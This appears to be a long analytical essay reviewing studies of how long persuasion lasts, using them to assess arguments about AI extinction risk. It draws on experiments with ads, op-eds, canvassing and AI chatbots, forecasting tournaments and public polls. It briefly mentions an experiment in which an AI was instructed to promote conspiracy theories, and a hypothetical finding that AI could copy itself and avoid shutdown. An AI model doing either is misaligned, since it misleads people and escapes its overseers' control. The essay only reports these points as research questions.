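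According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, television advertising improved Perry's standing by an average of 4.73 percentage points in the weeks it aired. The following week, its effect on opinion was −0.17 points, or about zero. The experiment randomized only 18 markets, so these estimates are less precise than the number of interviews might suggest.

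Advertising effects also faded quickly in other campaigns. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) matched advertising records with surveys from the 2000 presidential election and estimated that the effect had a half-life of about four days, though a small part lasted at least six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the half-life was one to two days and there was no measurable lasting effect. Nobody randomised these advertisements, so the estimates depend on stronger assumptions than the Texas estimates.

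### Opinion pieces that last a month

The effects of newspaper opinion pieces lasted much longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, recruited 3,571 people on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to read nothing or one of five published articles. The articles argued for libertarian positions, such as a flat income tax, and took two to four minutes to read. Everyone answered the same policy questions immediately and again after 10 and 30 days.

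Each of the five articles changed readers' opinions on its own subject. On seven-point scales, the immediate effects ranged from 0.43 points (margin of error 0.19) for an article on climate change to 0.92 points (margin of error 0.16) for a defence of Wall Street. Readers' opinions on the other four subjects barely changed, so the articles had not simply made them more libertarian in general.

About half of each effect remained after 10 days, and there was little further decline by day 30. Coppock and colleagues had expected the decline to continue. With only the first and last surveys, they could not have distinguished this pattern from steady decay with a half-life of about a month. *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the article, changes several figures but none of the conclusions.

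### Ten minutes on the doorstep

An experiment in Miami found an effect that lasted three months. Canvassers visited voters unannounced and talked with them for about ten minutes, either about prejudice against transgender people or, as a placebo, about recycling. In the conversations about prejudice, they asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different and to consider what transgender people experience. The follow-up surveys looked like part of a general opinion study, and 501 people who had come to the door could take part.

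The conversations made voters about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a scale called a feeling thermometer. On a broader index of acceptance, the group that had discussed prejudice scored higher than the placebo group after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months.

The first survey came three days after the visit, so nobody knows how large the effect was when the canvasser left. If it had already halved, as the effects of the opinion pieces had by day 10, the surveys would not have shown it. The experiment shows that an effect can last from day 3 to month 3, but it can't provide a durability figure comparable with the others.

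The effect on support for a law against discrimination was less certain. On a scale from −3 to +3, it was 0.36 after six weeks, once the survey explained the word "transgender", and 0.30 after three months. The test statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.3 for both, so the later figure is barely distinguishable from zero.

### Conversations with AI systems

Several recent experiments have tested how long people stay persuaded after talking to an AI system. None concerned beliefs about AI risk, but they provide some of the best evidence on how persuasion fades.

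In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence tailored to each person's beliefs. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later.

In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to that article. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the original in direction, statistical significance and size. The journal was still evaluating that analysis when the notice appeared. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch,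 in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two experiments of their own. The basic effect therefore looks sound, but the exact figures may change.

Changes in political opinion faded more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, British adults discussed a policy with GPT-4o, and the researchers surveyed them again a month later. By then, 36% of the initial change remained for conversations on ten selected issues, and 42% for conversations on a much broader set. In the immigration experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 38% remained after five weeks.

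The longest follow-up, from September 2026, is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. It returned to British participants who had discussed political issues with an AI system or a human persuader 5 to 10 months earlier (median 10 months), and 2,782 people rated their views again. The effects below are percentage-point differences from people who had a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Immediate effect | Later effect | 95% interval for later effect | Durability |
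|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

The AI's effect was still detectable, but it could have been anywhere from 3% to 26% of its original size, and that range ignores any uncertainty in the immediate effect. For the human persuaders, the remaining share could have been anywhere from below zero to 26%, so we can't conclude from these figures that opinions changed by an AI last longer than those changed by a person. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, neither the AI nor the professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

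Together, the follow-ups at one month and ten months suggest that decay slows down. If an effect fell at a constant rate to 14% of its original size after ten months, more than 80% would remain after one month, but the earlier experiments found about 40%. If it kept falling at the rate of that first month, almost nothing would remain by the tenth. This comparison is only suggestive because it combines different AI models and issues, but the effects of the opinion pieces also fell quickly at first and then levelled off.

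### New information or a temporary reminder

Coppock and colleagues suggest that an immediate effect has two parts. An article gives readers new information, and it also brings certain considerations to mind just before they answer. Those considerations soon fade from mind, but readers keep the information. This would explain both the early drop and the stable level after it. It might also explain the Texas result, because Perry's main television advertisement offered landscapes, state pride and a few accomplishments, but little information.

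However, the Texas and opinion-piece experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question. Texas voters already knew their governor, whereas many readers of the opinion pieces had probably never thought about how to fund Amtrak, the American passenger railway. Voters could also ignore the advertisements, while the paid participants had an article in front of them.

If the explanation is right, durability depends on what the control group read. In the earlier invented example, an article on extinction raised risk estimates by 7 points compared with reading nothing and by 5 compared with a neutral article about AI data centres. Suppose the 2 points that come from being reminded of AI disappear within a month and half of the other 5 remain. Durability is then 36% (2.5 / 7) compared with reading nothing and 50% (2.5 / 5) compared with the neutral article. Some of the variation between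 studies may come from the choice of control.

A wish to please the researcher could also inflate the first measurement and then fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans* argues from its follow-up that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by inattention or eagerness to please. This argument is good but incomplete, because people may remember and repeat their earlier answer. To guard against this, Coppock and colleagues gave a random half of participants a distraction task in the 10-day survey.

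### Thinking it over and hearing it again

Psychologists have long thought that a change lasts longer when people work through the argument themselves. According to Hill and colleagues, some people update an overall opinion as they listen and keep it after forgetting the details. Others form an opinion when asked, using whatever they can recall, so the opinion lasts only as long as the memory does. Hill and colleagues cite an experiment by Chong and Druckman on urban growth in which most of the opinion change had decayed after 21 days, except among the few participants who most enjoyed effortful thinking.

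The Miami canvassers tried to get every voter to think this way by asking them to explain their views and talk about their own lives. The researchers could not be sure that this was why the effect lasted, because they did not test a conversation without those parts. Active discussion is evidently not needed for an effect to last, since about half the effect of reading an opinion piece for a few minutes remained after a month, at least as large a share as for the political conversations with AI.

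Repetition can also keep an effect going. Suppose a monthly podcast raises its listeners' risk estimates by 6 points each time, and 40% of any effect remains a month later. The total effect just after each episode will approach

6 + 2.4 + 0.96 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.4) = 10 points

and will fall to 4 just before the next one. The total will be lower if each repetition adds less than the one before. Hill and colleagues argue that many short-lived effects persist in practice because the messages behind them never stop. An experiment that delivers one article and then measures decay can't show what years of similar articles would do.

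### Counterarguments met later

People who hear one side of an argument often hear the other side later. The Miami researchers tested the effect of this by showing both groups an advertisement attacking transgender people. Support for the law fell in both groups, but the difference between them was 0.40, about the same as before. The margin of error for that difference was more than 0.4, though, so the advertisement could have wiped out much of the original difference. By the three-month survey, the advertisement's effect had gone.

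A correction aimed at the original argument may reverse a change in belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system. When the researchers told the system to argue for the theory, participants' belief in it rose, but later corrections reversed the increase.

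An argument about AI risk might keep its effect on a listener who hears doomsayers mocked in general, but lose it when the listener reads a good reply to its main premise. A researcher could test this by giving a rebuttal to a random half of the message group and a random half of the control group a week after the message. If the message's effect was 4 points without the rebuttal and 1 point with it, the rebuttal removed three quarters of the effect. The control group has to be included because a rebuttal may lower risk estimates even among people who never heard the argument.

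### Losing the people who changed back

Dropout can make an effect look more durable than it is if people who return to their old view are less likely to answer the follow-up survey. Suppose an article raises the risk estimates of 100 readers by 6 points each. A month later, 40 of them keep the whole increase and 60 are back to their old view, so 40% of the average increase remains. If 36 of the 40 answer the second survey but only 30 of the 60 do, the average increase among respondents is 3.3 points, and 55% of the effect appears to remain.

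Comparing the first answers of readers who stayed and readers who left won't reveal this problem, because the two may have begun to differ only after the first survey. In the opinion-piece experiment, between 66% and 70% of each group answered after 30 days. The similar rates are reassuring but don't rule the problem out.

### What this means for AI risk arguments

The main studies of AI risk arguments stopped too early to measure how long any change lasted. Hoes and Gilardi questioned participants immediately after showing them headlines, AI Impacts repeated its question within minutes, and the Harvard survey covered only one evening. The Existential Risk Observatory's 2023 media study assumed that about half of the effect would last but did not test this. Gates's follow-up with AI researchers came months later but relied on self-reports.

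Judging by the opinion pieces, a reasonable guess is that half of an informative article's effect remains after a month, and probably less after that. If a talk raised risk estimates by 5 points and the effect faded like those of the political conversations with AI, about 2 points would remain after a month and 0.7 after ten months. Changes in risk estimates could fade differently, however. Many people have no settled view on extinction from AI, so they may have little to return to, but the next thing they read may also easily change their view again.

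News about AI makes durability even harder to measure, because people in a control group in 2026 are likely to come across warnings about AI within weeks. Researchers should report durability along with the change in each group's average, and ask both groups what they have heard about AI since the first survey.

Detecting the 0.7 points left after ten months would take about 20,000 people per group at the second survey. Asking everyone for a risk estimate before the message would probably reduce that number less than it would in a single-day study, because answers given months apart are less closely related.

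An organiser who can't afford a study of that size could instead ask people to do something soon after the talk, before its effect fades. Hill and colleagues found that the short-lived effects of advertising in 2000 carried over into votes when the advertisements ran close to Election Day. Similarly, someone who signs up for a course on the night of a talk may keep attending after the talk's effect on their risk estimate has faded. A researcher can test this by offering the course to everyone in both groups and comparing how many in each are still attending at the end.

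## Long discussions between people who already disagree

Talks and books mostly reach people who want to hear the argument. Researchers can avoid this by choosing participants with opposing views, or selecting them at random, and paying them to engage for weeks. Payment can lead sceptics to read the case for AI risk even if they weren't open to it beforehand. Long discussions also give people time to absorb arguments that are too detailed for a one-page article.

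### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 specialists, 32 of them in AI, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Both groups estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change.

Participants first made private forecasts, then discussed them in teams online. Specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments only later, when some participants were already tiring. The institute paid cash prizes to people whose teammates found their comments and explanations most useful. It also set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. For long-range questions, it rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, because a bonus for being right about 2100 would motivate nobody. The risk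 estimates below are participants' own views, which the institute did not reward.

These incentives did not remove self-selection. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a public call for volunteers, asked applicants to fill in a form about their views on existential risk, and about 500 people applied. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

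Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the main figures for extinction from AI by 2100 in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

| | First forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Specialists' estimate divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

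The gap in points halved because the specialists lowered their estimate by more than the superforecasters lowered theirs. The superforecasters' change alone would have widened the gap. On balance, four months of discussion left these skilled sceptics slightly less worried about AI risk.

The fall in the specialists' forecasts is hard to interpret. Karger suggests that the superforecasters may have persuaded them, or that news of growing attention to AI safety may have reassured them. The change is statistically significant only if the forecasts are treated as independent, which they weren't, because the participants spent months reading one another's comments.

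Dropout may also have contributed. About 51% of the specialists left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Suppose eight specialists start with estimates of 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 20 and 30%. Their median is 6%. If the three most worried leave, the median of the other five is 3%, although nobody has changed their mind. Karger thinks the people who left would probably not have changed their estimates much, but the median can shift this way even if that is true. Comparing the first and last answers of only those who finished would rule out this problem.

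Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side "materially moved the other's views". They find this easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views, since a wrong forecast about 2100 would not embarrass anyone soon. In support, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. But someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after a long build-up would also make ordinary forecasts about the near future, so the first finding is weak evidence of bias.

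The way a question is asked can change people's estimates more than months of debate. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of AI extinction risk was 2%. It then showed the same people the known probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million. In later work, the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. Nobody has run this test on specialists or superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but the 600,000-fold change caused by a list of examples makes a change from 6% to 3% look less impressive.

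### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

Some readers of the tournament results thought the participants had not engaged seriously enough. The institute responded with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024.

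The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. All had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group was 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

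The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Sceptics read a series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group listed them itself.

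The estimates below are for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Nearly all of the convergence again came from the concerned participants. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it isn't clear whether they moved up or down as a group.

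The participants' explanations suggest that the discussions had little to do with the fall in their estimates. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they now expected a better response from policymakers or society. Their estimates went from 60% to 30%, 25% to 20% and 21% to 18%, which accounts for about three quarters of the total fall across the group's 11 estimates (38 of roughly 51 points). Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from a catastrophe to an AI takeover that stops short of one, and one gave no reason.

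People can be wrong about why they changed their minds, as the experiments on self-reported change showed. The participant who halved their estimate also said that news was only part of the reason. But without a comparison group that followed the news and skipped the discussions, participants' own explanations are the best evidence available, and they suggest that events changed their minds.

### How much one discovery could settle

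Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their risk estimates most. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. For each of the most promising, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes and what their risk estimate would be if it was.

One illustrative crux from Rosenberg and colleagues shows how the calculation works. A concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen. If it does, their estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, it must rise to 29.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 25%:

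0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 points.

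That figure averages over both possible answers, so a crux can score poorly even if one answer would change people's estimates a lot. Karger said that the sceptics gave this finding only about a 1% chance, but would raise their estimates from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. They could not consistently have expected much more movement than that, because someone who saw a 20% chance of ending up with an estimate of 1% should already have an estimate of at least 0.2%.

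The cruxes also rely on people predicting how they will react to future news. In the 2024 panel study of Donald Trump's supporters, people who said they would not vote for him if he were convicted did not turn against him after his conviction. The forecasters may know themselves better, but the 5% is their own prediction, and nobody has yet observed it. The researchers also did not ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened together.

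Commonly discussed topics, such as AI's economic effects and its progress in many skills, made poor cruxes. A more informative crux was whether others in the participant's own group would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, though participants could also want to fit in. If so, a talk that persuades one respected sceptic could have a larger effect than a survey of its audience would show.

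### Small movements and weak arguments

That sceptics were at about 0.1% after 80 hours of hearing the case for AI risk doesn't necessarily mean the case is weak. There are several problems with that inference, and the first is arithmetic. Evidence multiplies a person's odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Learning something that is three times as likely to be true if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't should therefore triple a person's odds of a catastrophe.

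| Estimate before | Estimate after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | +0.2 |
| 1% | 2.9% | +1.9 |
| 25% | 50% | +25 |

All three people have responded equally and correctly to the same evidence, but a study that measures change in percentage points would find a huge effect on the third and almost none on the first. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median fell by 5 percentage points, 250 times as much as the 0.02 points by which the sceptics' median rose. The changes in odds were similar in size, with a fall of a quarter for the concerned group and a rise of a fifth for the sceptics. Studies that include people with very low estimates should therefore report changes in odds as well as in percentage points.

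Another problem is that both groups had heard the arguments before. The sceptics had spent months discussing AI risk in the tournament, and the concerned group worked on the subject. The researchers made this worse by choosing sceptics whose tournament forecasts were still below 1%. This excluded anyone the tournament had persuaded to go higher, so the sceptics who took part were people the argument had already failed to persuade.

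Both sides also argued at the same time. If the case for AI risk doubled the odds a sceptic gave to the risk and the replies halved them, the sceptic would end up where they began, even though both sets of arguments were persuasive. An experiment that gives people only one side measures the effect of that side alone, so its results can't be compared directly with these. Researchers could separate the effects of the two sides by giving some sceptics only the case for AI risk for the first four weeks, others only the case against it, and everyone both after that.

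Finally, the study had no control group. The sceptics' estimates might have fallen without the discussions, so estimates that stayed level could be a sign of persuasion. A better study would recruit 22 sceptics instead of 11, randomly assign half to discuss something unrelated for the same pay, and ask both groups for estimates at the end. Even then, 11 people per group would be enough to detect only a very large effect.

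Still, more time or better explanation would probably not have brought the participants together quickly, since they understood each other's arguments, had weeks to think and were mostly satisfied with their opponents. Sceptics generally said they would be persuaded by demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, not by chains of theoretical reasoning. The arguments as they stood in 2023 had little further effect on this audience.

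The two groups also disagreed less than their answers to the headline question suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, so a survey with only that question would have shown little disagreement.

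Researchers in other fields also seldom give up their positions after working with an opponent. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such a project had shifted their own or their opponent's beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. These are self-reports, but they suggest the AI forecasters were not unusually stubborn.

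### Events since 2022

In September 2025, three years after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions whose answers were known by then. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the specialists. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had expected in 2035 and the specialists in 2030.

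Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. This weakens what might otherwise be a reasonable case for superforecasters to trust the specialists more on extinction. The institute scored old forecasts and did not report new risk estimates from the same people, so we don't know whether the surprise changed their minds. There is some reason to expect only a small change, since sceptics had said when discussing their cruxes that progress in AI's abilities would matter less to them than evidence of AI seeking power.

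The tournament and the collaboration recorded what fewer than 200 people thought in 2022 and 2023, so they can't show how far apart similar groups would be today. Asking the original participants again would be cheap, and researchers could compare their reasons for any change with those they gave in 2023. But this would still be a before-and-after survey, and three years of news could also have changed their views.

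### Knowing the terms and worrying about the risk

If discussion rarely changes experts' minds, that may be because sceptics have never properly encountered the arguments. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the February 2025 survey with the randomly assigned readings mentioned earlier. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part.

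To measure exposure, Field asked respondents to rate their familiarity with four AI safety terms, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had *heard* of it, but that figure excludes people who had heard of it or knew a little about it.

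People who were more familiar with the term were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. 15% of people who knew that term agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

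Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But worry could easily lead to familiarity instead, by giving people more reason to read about AI and learn its vocabulary. A third factor could also produce both. About 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the study. They knew the terms because of their work, which they had probably chosen because they were worried. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

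That small group could account for the whole correlation with instrumental convergence. Suppose safety researchers averaged 3.5 on a familiarity scale from 0 to 4, everyone else averaged 1.2, and the standard deviation across all respondents was 1.3. The difference between the two groups would produce a correlation of about −0.22, even if familiarity made no difference within either group. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers.

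Knowing a term is also a poor measure of whether someone has encountered the argument. Just over half of respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many accepted something close to instrumental convergence without knowing its name. Others may know the term from a critic's rebuttal. At the Harvard talk, too, people who said they knew the subject well were not significantly more worried than newcomers before the talk began.

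The part of the survey that randomly assigned readings is a better test of whether exposure causes worry. Readers became slightly more concerned, but Field could not distinguish the effect from chance. Only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 for each of the four readings. With a standard deviation of 1.2 on the five-point scale, a simple comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect several times larger than the quarter-point that Hoes and Gilardi found with headlines. Field interprets the small changes as a sign of robust worldviews, but the readings took under five minutes and the sample was too small to support that conclusion.

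### Drawing people by lot

Forecasters and AI researchers are not typical of the public. Researchers can use a deliberative poll, a method developed by political scientist James Fishkin, to find out how long discussion affects ordinary citizens. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite people from it to discuss an issue in small groups, with balanced briefing materials and a chance to question experts. They then repeat the survey. Citizens' assemblies also choose members at random, but they usually aim to produce recommendations and often have no control group.

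Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has used the method on AI. In 2023 it worked with Meta on a forum in which about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. That topic is very different from extinction risk, so changes of opinion in the forum are little evidence of how discussion would change people's risk estimates.

Randomly inviting people to a deliberative poll on extinction doesn't produce a random audience, because people choose whether to attend. Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people and 1,000 agree to come. If the control group consists of people who refused, a difference between the groups could reflect who agreed to come rather than the effect of the discussion. The organisers should instead randomly assign half of the 1,000 to attend and half only to answer the surveys. If 350 of the 500 assigned to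 attend turn up, the organisers can estimate the effect on those who came by dividing the difference between the two groups of 500 by 70%, as in an encouragement design. The result still applies only to the one in ten people who were willing to attend.

With balanced materials, as in the debates between forecasters, the average may stay level while individuals move in both directions. Organisers can detect this by measuring how much each person's answer changes between the two surveys, then comparing the spread of those changes in the discussion and control groups. If the standard deviation is 18 points among people assigned to the discussions and 12 in the control group, the discussions changed people's answers, even if the two groups' averages are identical.

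## Telling persuasion from change in the wider public

People who warn about AI also hope to persuade those who will never attend a talk or join a study. National polls reach some of them, but a rise in worry from one poll to the next doesn't by itself show that the arguments are working. The second poll may have reached different people from the first. Even if it reached the same people, news about AI may have changed their minds.

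Call the average answer F in the first poll and S₂ in the second. Let S₁ be the average that the second poll's respondents would have given at the time of the first. Then

S₂ − F = (S₂ − S₁) + (S₁ − F)

S₂ − S₁ is how much the same people changed their views. S₁ − F is the difference in composition, meaning that the two polls reached people whose views already differed.

If the polls interview different people, nobody has measured S₁, but researchers can estimate it from traits they recorded both times. In this invented example, the second poll reached more people with computing degrees:

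| Group | Share of first poll | Share of second poll | Named AI as a danger, first poll | Named AI as a danger, second poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing degree | 20% | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Everyone else | 80% | 60% | 10% | 15% |

The overall share naming AI rises from 20% to 35%. If nobody had changed their answer, the second poll would still have found 30% (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10). The changed mix of respondents therefore accounts for 10 of the 15 points, and people changing their answers accounts for the other 5. Those 5 points could come from arguments, events or anything else that happened between the polls.

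The calculation works only with traits that the argument can't change. If researchers sort people by whether they follow AI news, and a talk persuades someone to start following it, that person's change of mind will look like a difference in composition. Political labels can cause the same problem. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned about this in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals probably became more worried, but some worried people may also have started calling themselves liberals.

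Arithmetic can sometimes rule out a change in who belongs to a group as the main cause of a shift in the group's opinion. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. In that time, about a quarter of the group turned 30 and were replaced by new adults. If those who left were typical and nobody who stayed changed their mind, 94% of the new adults would have had to be more concerned than excited to produce the rise. Most of the rise must therefore have another cause, most likely that people who stayed in the group changed their minds.

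### From 7% to 34%

The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they name AI, robots or computers, but not if they name only "technology". The question doesn't mention AI, so people aren't prompted to name it.

| Survey | Share naming AI | Change in points | Margin of error for the change |
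|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 4 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | 6 |
| 2026, by the end of August | 34% | +10 | 7 |

*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (existential risk), the Observatory's post on the latest result, reports a sample of 300 people from Prolific. The first two surveys had about 350 people each because they used the opening question from the Observatory's media experiments. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be due to chance. The last rise is probably real, but its size among all Prolific users could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points.

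The post also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now growing faster. It grew by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025 and about 1.25 points a month after that if the latest survey was in August. The difference of 0.8 points a month has a margin of error of about 1.1, so the results are also compatible with a steady rise since April 2024.

These margins account only for chance variation, not for changes in who uses Prolific or for the platform's liberal lean, which a reader of the Observatory's first study pointed out. If liberals and conservatives changed their views as they did in the YouGov polls, a sample with two liberals for every conservative would show a rise of about 12 points, compared with 9 in an evenly divided sample. A survey can therefore exaggerate a trend even if the political mix of its respondents stays the same.

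The post doesn't treat the 34% as very meaningful by itself, because some participants didn't take the questions seriously and some contradicted themselves. It suggests that faster AI progress and a "rogue AI summer" of heavy media coverage may have caused the rise. Both are mainly events, although the coverage may have included arguments too.

When *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reported the December result, readers also objected that someone may know the case for AI risk and still think three other dangers are more likely. Otto replied that few people have three other serious worries about extinction. He had also asked people for probabilities, but many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even though they saw no existential risk from AI. The two measures had usually moved together.

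YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a survey can understate concern about AI when it limits how many risks people can choose. In August 2025, it asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three possible causes of extinction from a list. Among Democrats, 12% chose AI and 56% chose climate change; among Republicans, 18% chose AI and 12% chose climate change. Climate change may have taken a place that Democrats would otherwise have given to AI. In March 2026, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* asked directly whether people were concerned that a technology would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats said they were, compared with 37% of Republicans.

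### Larger polls with other questions

Across both parties, 16% chose AI from YouGov's list in August 2025, almost the same as the 17% who chose it in 2023. Four months later, the Observatory found 24%. Awareness may have jumped that autumn, or Prolific's users may have been growing more aware while the wider public was not.

Polls about AI in general also show less movement than the Observatory's series. Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The overall figure stayed flat even though concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% said in September 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. These polls don't contradict the Observatory's,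 because people can come to see AI as a possible cause of extinction without changing their view of its effect on their own lives.

Differences in question wording can make opinion appear to change when it hasn't. YouGov (2023) found that 43% of 1,989 adults were concerned that AI would end the human race. In March 2026 it found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would do so, and that September Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Some of the 32-point gap between the two 2026 polls must come from the wording, because people can agree that AI could threaten survival without being concerned that it will end the human race. A chart of the three figures would still appear to show a surge in concern over the summer.

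Other polls from that autumn do not measure change over time. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a September poll taken after warnings from industry figures, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in October. Each is a useful baseline for anyone who asks the same question again.

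### Following the same people

A panel removes most of the composition problem by interviewing the same people twice.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on two rounds of interviews with a panel of Americans recruited by random sampling. The first round, in February and March 2026, had 1,330 participants, and the second, in June and July, had 1,320. Of these, 1,241 people took part in both. The first column below compares all participants in each round, and the second includes only the people who took part in both.

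| Opinion | Change between rounds | Average change within persons |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes new data centres in their area | +11.8 (±4.9) | +12.5 (±3.6) |
| Expects AI's impact on the US to be negative | −2.4 (±4.8) | −1.4 (±3.7) |

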